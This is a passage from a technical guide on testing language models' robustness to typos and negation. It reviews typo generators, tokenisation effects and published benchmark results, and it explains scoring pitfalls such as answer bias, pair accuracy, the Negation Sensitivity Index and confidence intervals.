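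The most useful human baseline comes from people who answer the tester's own items with the same instructions as the model and no time limit. Where they disagree, the tester can show them a paraphrase of each reading. If they recognise that they misread the sentence, the item is hard but valid and should stay in the test. If they stand by different readings, as they might with "I didn't see nobody", the item has no single right answer and the tester should remove it. A model that fails the remaining items as often as people do has no unusual weakness, but it may still make too many errors for a program that reads maintenance logs.

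## Testing typos

A typo should not change a model's answer if a reader can still tell which word was intended. "The kettel is quiet" means the same as "The kettle is quiet", so a sentiment classifier that labels them differently has made a mistake. A typo test is therefore an invariance test and can use unlabelled text.

Readers use the sentence as well as the spelling to recover the intended word. "Form" is spelt correctly, but in "a letter form my bank" readers will understand it as "from". The most direct way to check that a typo is recoverable is to show people only the altered sentence and ask them to type what the writer meant. If they don't restore the original, the item doesn't belong in the test.

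### Making typos

Most typo generators use four edits, each of which imitates a slip of the fingers:

| Edit | "kettle" becomes | What the typist did |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | kettke | Hit the key next to "l" |
| Insert | kettlke | Hit "l" and the key next to it |
| Delete | ketle | Missed a key |
| Swap | kettel | Typed two letters in the wrong order |

A program that picks replacement letters at random will also produce "kettxe", an unlikely typo for "kettle" because "x" is far from "l". A keyboard model avoids this by allowing only neighbouring keys. It has to match the user's layout, since "a" is next to "s" on an English keyboard but next to "z" on a French one.

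Keyboard models of this kind suit scripts that people type letter by letter. Chinese users usually type a word's pronunciation in Latin letters (pinyin) and pick the characters from a list, so a mistake can produce a valid but wrong character. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers the equivalent problem in Japanese and cites READIN, a Chinese benchmark that includes pinyin mistakes. In Korean, several letters form one syllable block, so a mistake can damage part of a block.

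The alternative is to collect errors that people have really made. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) uses French errors from Wikipedia's edit history, Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers, and German errors from both kinds of source. Of about 40 German errors examined, 34% reflected how the word sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. A keyboard model would rarely produce the errors based on sound.

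Collections of real errors cover only some words and include mistakes other than typos. The German collection had errors for 1,344 words, enough to replace about 40% of the words in the test text. Many of the French edits corrected a wrong verb form or a word that sounds the same as the right one. A sensible compromise is to generate most of the typos, because a program can put them in any word as often as needed, and to use a smaller set of real errors to check that the results hold for those too.

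### Typos that change the meaning

Some small edits produce a sentence that reads well and means something else:

| Intended | After the edit |
|---|---|
| I would not buy this kettle again. | I would now buy this kettle again. |
| You can't take this with alcohol. | You can take this with alcohol. |
| The reaction was atypical. | The reaction was typical. |
| She takes prednisolone. | She takes prednisone. |
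| The dose is 15 mg. | The dose is 51 mg. |

A model that changes its answer here is right to do so, and an invariance test would count it as a failure. A few rules prevent most of these cases:

- Discard an edit if the result is another real word, unless readers still recover the original. The word list has to include drug names if the texts are medical.
- Leave numbers alone, whether the text gives them in digits or in words.
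- Leave names alone if the answer depends on them, along with any word that the question asks about.
- Leave negation cues out of the general typo test and give them a test of their own. "The kettle is nto quiet" should get the same answer as "The kettle is not quiet".
- Put typos only in the text to be judged, not in the instructions or the list of permitted answers.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) applies the last rule to programming tasks by putting typos only in the description of what the code should do. A typo in the code itself could stop the program from running, and that failure wouldn't show whether the model understood the request.

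These rules make the test less realistic, because people do mistype doses and leave out "not". But when nobody can tell what the writer meant, the model should ask, and testing that requires separate items whose expected answer is a clarifying question.

### How many words to alter

If a program alters each word of a 20-word sentence with probability 0.1, it changes 20 × 0.1 = 2 words on average. The probability that it changes no words is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so about 12% of such sentences stay intact.

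A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can't fail on an intact sentence, so including these sentences lowers the measured failure rate. If 88% of the sentences are altered and the model fails on 20% of those, its failure rate over all sentences is about 17.6%. With five-word sentences, 59% stay intact, and the same model appears to fail on about 8%. The tester should remove the intact sentences before calculating the rate, or alter a fixed number of words in each sentence.

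Setting a fixed percentage of words to change doesn't guarantee that a sentence will contain a typo. Ten per cent of a four-word sentence is 0.4 words, which rounds to zero. Some edits also have no effect, such as swapping the two t's in "kettle". A program that inserts real misspellings may select a word it has none for. For this reason, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports the share of words that actually changed alongside the probability the researchers set.

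A test's difficulty also depends on whether the typo rate refers to words or to characters. Altering each character with probability 0.1 changes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of five-letter words, so two tests labelled "10% typos" can differ fourfold in the share of words they alter.

Even at the right rate, most typos land in words that don't decide the answer. If two of 20 words change at random, the deciding word stays intact in 90% of the sentences. This partly explains the low failure rates in Ribeiro and colleagues' typo test. A stricter test uses two altered versions of each sentence, one with a typo in the deciding word ("The kettle is brokne") and one with a typo elsewhere ("The kettel is broken"). More failures on the first version suggest the model has trouble recovering the misspelt word. Similar rates on both suggest any unusual spelling disturbs it.

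### Why spelling matters to a language model

A person sees that "expkains" is nearly "explains". A language model doesn't receive the letters directly, and the two words can look very different in the form it does receive:

1. Before training, developers build a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces that most often occur together, so frequent words end up as one token.
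2. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and adjusts it during training. The numbers for "explains" reflect the many contexts in which the word occurred.
3. "Expkains" has no token of its own, so the tokeniser (the program that cuts up the text) has to build it from smaller pieces. These might be "exp", "k" and "ains", although the cut varies between tokenisers.
4. None of these pieces means "explains". The model has to combine them and use the rest of the sentence to work out the word, and an error at this stage affects everything that follows.

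The word comes from a sentence in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors come from the broken-up tokens or just from the longer input. They gave Llama 3.1-8B several versions of 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Two versions had typos in 10% of the words, and two had extra words but no typos.

| Version | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
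|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4 |
| Fillers such as "um" | 63 | 68.6 |
| Neutral extra words | 62 | 66.2 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 62 | 64.2 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2 |

The result is not clear-cut, because with 500 problems each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, and the model scored higher on text with swapped letters than on text with neutral extra words. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, with the same model, benchmark and typo rate, accuracy fell 18 points with neighbouring-key typos and 28 with swaps, so this comparison reproduces only a small part of the effect it was meant to explain.

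Their better evidence comes from an analysis of 4,160 cases, in which a right answer was more likely to turn wrong the more a typo had broken up the tokens. Once they accounted for how broken up the tokens were, the number of extra tokens did not add to the risk.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the models' attention went to the damaged tokens. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the share was between 17% and 53%, depending on the model. Reducing the model's attention to unusual tokens made its answers worse, which suggests that it uses those tokens to reconstruct the word.

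A cleaner way to isolate the effect of tokens is to split a correctly spelt word into unusual tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* compares this kind of change with typos. If a model handles "explains" split into three tokens but not "expkains", the problem is the wrong letter and not just the number of tokens.

### Early results from machine translation

In an influential early study, Belinkov and Bisk showed that typos could make systems fail even if they scored well on clean text. They tested three translation systems that worked with characters or pieces of words. The scores below are for German to English and use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

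| German text | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8 | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Two letters swapped | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| One neighbouring-key error | 6.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Real errors | 14.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 |

These conditions are extreme, since the neighbouring-key version has an error in every word and the swapped version has one in every word of four letters or more. Even so, a native German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled text on which the systems failed. Real errors seem less harmful here, but they affected only about 40% of the words, so the scores don't show that they are easier to handle.

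Spell checking helped only partly. Google Translate's score for German fell from 38.7 to 18.6 when the text contained real errors, and rose to 25.0 after Belinkov and Bisk accepted a spell checker's first suggestion for every mistake. For Czech, spell checking lowered the score slightly.

They then trained charCNN on text with errors. The results for French show how narrow the improvement was:

| Errors in the training text | Score on neighbouring-key errors | Score on real errors |
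|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Neighbouring-key | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled, neighbouring-key and real | 35.3 | 31.8 |

The model trained on neighbouring-key errors had learned to handle only that kind of error. A tester who had used only those errors would have concluded that the problem was solved. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* later reported, however, that training on a mixture of simple artificial errors did improve translation of text with real ones. Both results are reasons to include several kinds of error in the test.

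### MulTypo

Much of the later work on typos used English text and paid little attention to how people type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, addressed both gaps with MulTypo, a typo generator for 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Greek, Hindi and Russian. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the chosen rate by the number of words and round the result to get the number of typos.
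2. Pick a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. Skip numbers and one-letter words.
3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, and the weights rise from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last, because people seldom mistype the start of a word.
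4. Pick an edit. Replacing, deleting and swapping each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting has 15.25%. Replacements and insertions use the key to the left or right in the same row, and swaps involve only letters typed with different hands.
5. Check that the edit has changed the word and doesn't undo an earlier edit. Then halve the word's chance of being picked again and return to step 2.

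Zhao and colleagues leave numbers unchanged because they want to measure the effect of typos, not of altered quantities. This makes the typos slightly less realistic.

At least 15 people per language judged whether typos looked natural. Each saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a generator that made the same four types of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 from the other generator. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. The evidence is weaker for Bengali and Georgian, where only three and four of the 15 judges, respectively, were native speakers.

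The main experiment covered 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. It used three sizes from each family, each in a pretrained-only version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The five tasks were NLI, reading comprehension, exam questions, school maths and translation. The next table gives the average scores of the instruction-following versions over all tasks and supported languages, with typos at a rate of 10%. The scores without typos and the drops in points are calculated from the other two columns.

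| Model | Without typos | With typos | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-1B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2-1B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2-13B | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
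| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

In each family, the largest model lost about as many points as the smallest, or more. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the relative drops that larger models are somewhat more robust. The relative drop is smaller for the larger models in Gemma and OLMo, but not in Qwen, and it is smaller mainly because those models start from a much higher score.

The effect of typos varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. At a rate of 10%, typos hardly affected Qwen's NLI score. Maths scores fell most. At a rate of 40%, those of Gemma's instruction-following models dropped from around 48 to 33. Training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models less sensitive to typos.

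The effect of typos also depended on the language. With 10% typos, Gemma's average in English rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5, while in Russian it fell from 57.3 to 50.5. Qwen's average in Bengali fell from 38.3 to 31.6. Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English, where the typos are in the other language.

Adding worked examples to the prompt did not make the models more resistant to typos, even though the examples themselves contained typos followed by correct answers. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. Gemma and Qwen improved with up to three, but the gap between their performance on clean and misspelt text stayed nearly the same.

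A final experiment compared three sources of typos, using Gemma 3-4B in English, German, French and Hindi. These are its scores on maths:

| Source of typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that ignore the keyboard | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Real edits from Wikipedia | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

When 10% of words are misspelled, MulTypo and the real errors give almost the same score, while edits that ignore keyboard layout make the model look worse. At 70%, MulTypo hurts performance far less than the real errors do. Some of the real errors, which come from Wikipedia, replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. The agreement at 10% is the more useful result because few people misspell 70% of their words.

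### Results from 2026

Recent studies disagree on how much typos matter, even at similar rates. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effects, from tests of six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on seven tasks in French. Each of the 4,200 test items had a light and a heavy version, and the heavy version added more edits to the light one. A third of the items had neighbouring-key typos, in 5% of the words in the light version and 10% in the heavy one. The others had missing accents or apostrophes.

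Accuracy on the heavy versions fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points, averaged over the three kinds of edit, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the six models. Neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy the most. Yu and colleagues had excluded numbers and known cases in which an edit produces another real word. Two language models then screened all the items, and people reviewed 236 of them. Four items needed replacing.

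The models' probabilities got worse more consistently than their answers did. A model can keep the right answer but give it a lower probability, and a few more typos may then change the answer to a wrong one. A tester with access to the probabilities can therefore spot a weakness before accuracy falls.

Zhu and colleagues found much larger drops in English when 10% of the words had typos. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent on four benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, everyday physics, choosing how a text continues, and school maths.

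| Model | Original | Neighbouring-key typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Numbers may account for part of the difference between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues report that numeric tokens dominate the failures on maths problems. Their edits change a random character in each selected word. Unless such a program skips numbers, a swap can turn "16" into "61", which changes the right answer. This might also help explain why GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning, since careful reasoning from a wrong number leads to a wrong answer. Repeating the test without editing numbers would show whether they contribute to the difference.

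Altered numbers can't be the whole explanation, because neighbouring-key typos cut Gemma 2-9B's accuracy on the everyday physics questions from 84.3% to 67.3%. The studies also differ in their models, languages and scoring methods, and finding out which of these matters would require testing the same models on both sets of items.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports an even steeper fall for Llama 3.1-8B, whose accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark dropped from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in only 5% of the words. But it also reports 68.8% accuracy with typos in 75% of the words and calls this a further decline, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The result is weak evidence until someone repeats the measurement.

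Typos affect some models far more than others. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 open models on recognising what a user wants from a digital assistant. Among the 28 with reasonable scores on clean text, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.3 points to typos, while the others lost between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2-7B had the best accuracy on clean text (71.8%) but lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B.

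That comparison used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so small differences in rank mean little. A larger test can be more stable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) generated its whole benchmark three times, and scores for any one model and type of typo differed by at most 0.57 points. It also tested two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and both lost more accuracy when typos damaged letters inside syllable blocks than when spaces were missing.

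Most of these tests leave the instructions free of typos, but real users misspell those too. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tests the effect of errors in the request for a translation. Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy phrasing, though the harm was often to things like instruction-following rather than to the translation itself. The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors. Otmakhova and colleagues also found that models were less sensitive to misspellings than to changes that keep the text fluent, such as negation.

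### Typos in messages from patients

Small changes in accuracy matter more when a model gives medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3-70B, on 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine versions of each text. One had typos, and the others had changes such as extra spaces, lower-case text, more colourful language or a different gender for the patient.

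Another language model extracted three recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The tested models can give different advice for the same text, so Gourabathina and colleagues ran the originals repeatedly and subtracted this variation. The table gives the remaining effects in percentage points. "Wrongly reduced care" means the edit led the model to recommend less care than clinicians had judged necessary.

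| Effect | Typos | Colourful language |
|---|---|---|
| Changed advice on managing at home | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Changed advice on seeing a clinician | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Changed advice on tests or referrals | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| Wrongly reduced care: managing at home | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Wrongly reduced care: seeing a clinician | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.6 |
| Wrongly reduced care: tests or referrals | −0.1 (not significant) | 2.3 |

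Typos made the advice less consistent, but of the nine edits, they had the smallest effect on wrongly reduced care for each of the three recommendations. The evidence for the study's warning that non-clinical details can lead models to withhold care therefore comes mainly from the other edits.

In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, some of them through a simulated conversation. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. The other edits had similar effects (putting the text in lower case lowered it by 6.3 to 7.7 points), so the drop isn't evidence of a particular difficulty with misspelt words. Gourabathina and colleagues also used older models, and current ones may behave differently.

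It is unclear whether doctors would do better with the same typos. MIT News reported in 2025 that the edits did not affect clinicians' accuracy in the researchers' follow-up work. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with ten physicians and finds the models more sensitive, but only to changes in gender and tone, and none of its edits adds typos.

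## Scoring the answers

The same model can look reliable or broken depending on how a tester counts its answers. A reader who sees only a single percentage can also miss a tendency to answer "yes", an unfair answer key or a sample much smaller than it seems.

### Items and pairs

When every item has a known answer, the failure rate is simply 100% minus item accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Pair accuracy is stricter, because the model has to get both members of a minimal pair right. Suppose each pair has one item whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", and "not" makes the difference:

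| How the model answers | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores "not", otherwise correct | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| 90% correct on each item, errors independent | 90% | 81% |

The first three models have the same item accuracy. Pair accuracy separates the model that guesses from the other two, but not the model that always answers "yes" from the one that ignores "not". To tell those two apart, the tester has to split the items twice, once by correct answer and once by whether they contain a negation.

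Item accuracy and pair accuracy are both worth reporting, because neither can be worked out from the other. If a model gets 160 of 200 items right, its 40 errors could fall in as few as 20 of the 100 pairs or as many as 40, so its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

### Accuracy before the edit

In an invariance test, the failure rate is the share of items on which the answer changes. Suppose a tester adds typos to 200 labelled reviews that are either positive or negative:

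| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right without typos | 168 | 22 |
| Wrong without typos | 4 | 6 |

The answer changed on 26 reviews, so the failure rate is 13%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. Of the 190 reviews that the model originally got right, it lost 22, or 11.6%. (Yoon and colleagues' answer change rate also starts from correct originals, but there a change is the desired result.)

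Suppose a second model gets only 104 of the 200 original reviews right and changes its answer on 4 of the 200 after the edit. Its failure rate is 2%, which looks much better than 13%, but its accuracy on the unedited reviews is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Accuracy on the unedited input is therefore needed alongside the failure rate, including for tests in which the answer should reverse. If the original texts have no labels, labelling a random hundred of them gives a rough estimate.

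### Answer bias and the competence floor

A benchmark from July 2026 measured answer bias, the tendency to give one answer whatever the question, in 29 models. Its 14,320 prompts test reasoning with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". The items work like these invented ones:

| Premise | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana will probably come. | Is it true that Ana might come? | yes |
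| Ana will probably come. | Is it false that Ana might come? | no |
| Ana might come. | Is it true that Ana will probably come? | no |
| Ana might come. | Is it false that Ana will probably come? | yes |

Only the first inference is valid. The researchers put the questions in five forms, each with a plain and a negated version, and varied the names and the social occasion. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0. The researchers turned off written reasoning where possible, and a program read only the first word of each answer.

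Their main measure is the competence floor:

floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is correct, accuracy where "no" is correct)

Each of these accuracies is the average of the results for valid and invalid inferences, so the more numerous valid ones don't dominate. A model that always says "yes" has a floor of 0%, and random guessing gives about 50%. The two accuracies and the last column in the table are calculated from the published results. All figures are percentages.

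| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | Floor | Floor, plain questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 81.8 | 67.5 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 57.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.6 | 45.5 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46.3 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 55.6 | 94.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 34.9 |
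| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8 | 93.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, and 11 were below 30%. Qwen3-0.6B answers "yes" to nearly everything, so its overall accuracy of 54.8% doesn't show skill. Llama 3.1-8B has almost no bias but is still close to chance on both kinds of question.

Scoring also needs a rule for answers that contain no clear "yes" or "no". DeepSeek-R1-7B gave such answers to 61.5% of the prompts. The researchers counted them as errors, which put its accuracy at 20.2%, although it was right on about half of the questions it did answer clearly. A tester should report the share of unclear answers separately, since failing to follow the format is a different problem from failing to understand "not".

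### The same negation in different words

The benchmark also compares questions that differ only in how they express the negation, such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?". Accuracy averaged 52.3% when the negation was a prefix and 33.6% when it was "not". It fell from 77.6% to 13.7% for Gemma 4-12B and from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A score of 13.7% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the model is consistently giving the opposite of the expected answer. Its answers may still be reasonable. Asked "Is it not correct that Ana might come?", many English speakers would say "yes" to mean that it is correct, but the answer key requires "no". The researchers acknowledge that the question can be read as a request for agreement. They have no human answers for comparison, so the 64 points may largely reflect disagreement with one reading of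 the question.

I think the key has a second problem. "Ana might come" doesn't establish that she will probably come, so "no" is a fair answer to "Is it true that she will probably come?" But the premise doesn't establish that this is false either, so a careful model could also answer "no" to the last question in the table of invented items, where the key requires "yes".

The results fit this explanation. All nine models above the floor got fewer than half of the negated questions about invalid inferences right, and Gemma 4-31B got 37.2%. But when the questions removed the ambiguity by asking whether it was "valid" or "invalid" to draw the conclusion, Gemma 4-31B's accuracy rounded to 100%.

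The strongest models' minimum scores are therefore low partly because of the answer key. The weaker models' bias is real, because it also appears on the plain questions, where only 10 of the 29 models beat chance.

For a negation test, the tester should report accuracy separately for items whose answer is "yes" and items whose answer is "no", and give the lower of the two alongside the average. It is safer to put the negation in the text and keep the question plain, as in "The door is not open. Is the door open?". If the text might not give the answer, the model needs a third option, "can't tell". The tester shouldn't report a score from one wording as the model's score on negation in general.

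### "Should" and "should not"

Some questions have no agreed answer, and a tester can then measure only whether the model is consistent. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, did this with 16 models and 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model has to agree or disagree with a proposal, which comes in four wordings:

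1. He should rob the store.
2. He should not rob the store.
3. He should save his daughter even if that means robbing the store.
4. He should not save his daughter if that means robbing the store.

Each model answered each wording of each dilemma 30 times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes 26,880 answers in all. A program counted an answer as endorsing the action if the model agreed with a proposal without "not" or disagreed with one that had "not". If P(f) is the share of endorsements under wording f, the Negation Sensitivity Index is

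NSI = max P(f) − min P(f).

An index of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means the model went from never endorsing the action to always endorsing it. Elkins and Chun also define a version that uses only the first two wordings, which isolates the effect of "not". They rank the models using all four wordings, so the ranking measures sensitivity to wording more broadly.

The table gives the endorsement rates by group in per cent. The last row averages the published index over the models in each group.

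| Wording | Chinese commercial (4 models) | US commercial (8) | Small open (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 37 | 25 | 24 |
| Should not do it | 21 | 34 | 77 |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 39 | 32 | 31 |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Mean index | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The index for individual models ranged from 0.18 (GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.86 (Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2-1B). Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.71, was closer to the small open models than to most of the commercial ones. Grok 4.1's index fell from 0.47 to 0.20 with reasoning turned on. The table is not evidence about open models in general, because the groups differ in model size and in how the researchers ran the models. All four models in the last column have between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

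A bias towards answering "disagree" would explain much of the small models' apparent 77% approval of forbidden actions. In the raw answers, they agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so they rejected about three quarters of both. They also rejected 69% of the proposals in the third wording and all of those in the fourth.

Elkins and Chun measure the imbalance by adding the two agreement rates for the first pair and subtracting 1. A model that consistently agrees with one of the two proposals and rejects the other gets 0, one that agrees with everything gets +1, and one that rejects everything gets −1. The small open models averaged −0.54, the US models −0.08 and the Chinese models +0.16.

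They call the small models' pattern blindness to negation, but the group averages can't distinguish this from a bias towards "disagree". Results on individual dilemmas give some evidence against blindness. The small open models agreed that the repairman should rob the store in 52% of cases, but never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored "not", the two rates would be about the same.

In another dilemma, about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, these models had an endorsement rate of 100% for both "should" and "should not". Under Elkins and Chun's formula, this means the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always rejected the statement that he should not. Those answers are consistent, but Elkins and Chun take them as a sign that the models ignored the negation.

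The index has two weaknesses. A model that answers at random endorses about half of the proposals under every wording, so with enough samples its index is close to 0, the best possible score. Chance variation also raises the index, because the index is the largest difference among four rates. With 30 answers per wording, a model that has a 50% chance of endorsing an action under every wording would get about 0.19 on average. Elkins and Chun therefore subtract the value expected from chance, which lowers Gemini 3 Flash's index from 0.18 to 0.07 but GPT-5.1's only from 0.18 to 0.16.

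### What human coding changed

Disagreeing that someone should not do something isn't the same as saying that they should. For example, a shop may be free to choose whether to give a refund. To find out how much this matters, two trained people read 198 of the answers, including the models' explanations, and recorded the position each answer really took. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.70), and the project lead settled the disagreements.

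The program had counted 102 of these answers as endorsements. The coders rejected 39 of them (38%), and in 25 of those 39 the model's explanation opposed the action. The coders found 64 endorsements in the whole sample, so the program's count was 59% too high. The error rate was highest for the fourth wording, at 46%.

In 26 of the 198 answers (13%), the model's explanation contradicted its decision. The small open models produced 21 of these. The required format put the decision before the explanation, so a model that reached a different conclusion while explaining could not revise its decision.

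After weighting the sample to match the full set of answers, Elkins and Chun estimate that models actually endorsed the action in 34% of cases under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the fourth wording. These estimates are rough because only about a quarter of the coded answers came from wordings without "not". But they are far below 77% and 100%, and endorsement falls from "should" to "should not" instead of rising.

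GPT-4o mini couldn't replace the coders. It matched their verdict on 81% of the answers but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. Letting models answer "it depends" therefore doesn't help if the program or model scoring the answers labels them all "agree" or "disagree".

An earlier account of the same design had no such check. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, reported on 23 models and used the same formula under another name. Several of its claims changed:

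| Subject | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with "should not" | Effectively endorses the action | Shows at most that the model doesn't forbid it |
| The two longer wordings | Logically equivalent to the short ones | Differ in more than negation |
| Why small open models did worse | Less investment in alignment | Size, access and other factors can't be separated |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Index of 0.00, perfectly stable | 0.18, or 0.07 after the correction for chance |
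| Cut-offs for the index | Fixed before the analysis | Describe gaps among these 16 models, not validated |

Other papers have repeated the claim that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% or 100% of the time. The claim needs the correction given in the later account, because the percentages measure how often the models disagreed with a sentence.

### How precise a failure rate is

Suppose a model fails on 12 of 200 independent items. Its failure rate is 6%, but another 200 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

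[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 failures in 200, this gives about 3.5% to 10.2%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when failures are rare. If the test finds no failures, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't proved that the model never fails.

A model that passes all 300 items may still have a true failure rate r above zero. The chance of passing all 300 is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 1%, so the upper bound on r is about 1% at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

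### Items that share a template

These formulas assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Items from the same template aren't separate evidence, because a model that fails on "I can't say I love the food" will probably also fail on "I can't say I love the flight".

The correlation ρ between items from the same template describes how alike their results are. It is 0 if the items fail independently and 1 if the model always passes or fails a whole template together. With m items per template, the effective number of independent items is

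n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose 300 items come from 5 templates of 60 and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.5 = 30.5, so the 300 items are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. If the model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent items. With 60 templates of 5 items and the same correlation, the divisor is 3, the 300 items are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the bound is about 3%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from an earlier test that had failures.

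Test data that varies only the names and occasions in a template can miss large effects of the template itself, as the benchmark on probability words shows. When the occasion was changed from a party to a meeting or a celebration, a model's accuracy differed by only 3.4 points on average between the best and worst occasion. The template mattered much more for one invalid inference, which came in two versions. In the first, two people will each probably attend an event, and the model should reject the conclusion that both probably will. In the second, one person will probably do each of two things, and the model should reject the conclusion that the person will probably do both. Qwen3-14B rejected the conclusion 100% of the time in the first version and 4% in the second.

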